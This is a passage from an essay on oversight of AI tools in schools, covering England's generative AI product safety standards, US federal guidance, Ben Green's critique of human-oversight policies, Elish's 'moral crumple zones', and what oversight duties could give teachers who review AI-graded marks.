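England's Department for Education puts more of the work on vendors. Under its *Generative AI: product safety standards*, revised in January 2026, vendors should test their products before release, filter harmful content throughout a conversation, record how students use the products and alert staff to problems. The revision added standards on students' thinking and mental health. For example, a product should encourage students to try a problem before it gives them the full answer.

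This approach suits problems that a teacher can't easily see, such as students' reliance on the plain chatbot in the Turkish experiment. However, the standards are guidance rather than a law like the AI Act, and a school still needs someone to read the alerts. The school also has to check the vendor's claims, which is difficult without the kind of large test a bias audit requires.

US federal guidance is less demanding than the EU AI Act. In a July 2025 letter to schools and other recipients of federal grants, the Education Department said they could spend the money on AI, including AI tutoring, and that educators should lead the use of AI. The letter didn't specify how much time or training educators would need to do this. The department has since withdrawn its guidance on AI bias. In practice, American teachers depend on state and district policies and on what vendors choose to provide.

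### False assurance and misplaced blame

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that a weak oversight rule can be worse than none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because officials and vendors can point to the human check and avoid asking whether anyone should use the systems at all.

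A school board might reject an AI grader that lowers strong students' marks by a point, but accept the same grader once the vendor says that teachers make the final decision. If the teachers then correct only half of the error, the school has adopted a harmful product because it was promised a check that doesn't make the product safe.

Green proposes that institutions justify a system before using it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and the public would then review that justification. A school district could do this for an AI grader by having several teachers mark 100 essays with it and 100 without it. Experts would then judge the marks without knowing which essays were marked with the AI's help. If the AI made the marks worse, the district wouldn't buy it. The trial would cost money and the district would have to repeat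 it when the model changed, but several districts could share the work.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with what happens after a failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a person in an automated system can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to take over. Much of the discussion afterwards was about their mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

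A teacher is in a similar position when a parent complains about an AI-proposed mark. Her name is on the approval, and both the vendor's terms and the school's policy require a professional to review all output. Even if she isn't morally responsible by Sterz and colleagues' account, the parent and the principal may blame her because she is the only person involved whom they can call into a meeting.

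### What a teacher could claim

Supporters of a legal duty can reply that it gives teachers leverage with their schools. Without it, a principal can tell a teacher to use the district's grading software despite the teacher's objections. Once the high-risk rules apply, the system must let its overseers reject any output, and the school must give them the authority to do so. A written right to override the software would help teachers who expect pressure to follow it, as several did in the study by Yin and colleagues.

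A teacher or her union could likewise use the duty to provide training and support to ask the school for the five hours a week that checking takes. Logs showing that she approved 150 marks in an hour could also help her show that the school had assigned an impossible task, though a principal might use them to accuse her of carelessness.

This reply meets Elish's objection better than Green's. It can move blame from the teacher to the school that failed to support her, but a teacher with full authority and five free hours may still miss many of the grader's errors. The reply also depends on national authorities enforcing the duties, which fall on schools and vendors. A teacher whose school refuses her time may have to rely on her union or on a regulator with many larger cases. On the Commission's reading, she could make the claim for an AI grader but not for the tutor that 26 students use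 in third period.

Schools could make the duty stronger by treating it as a condition of using AI. Before adopting an AI grader, a school would name the people who will check its marks, set aside time for this in their timetables, and plant errors to see how many they catch. If it couldn't find the time, or if the checkers missed too many errors, it wouldn't use the grader for marks that count. The Act doesn't spell out such a test, but a school that ran one could give a much better answer to a parent who complains about a mark.
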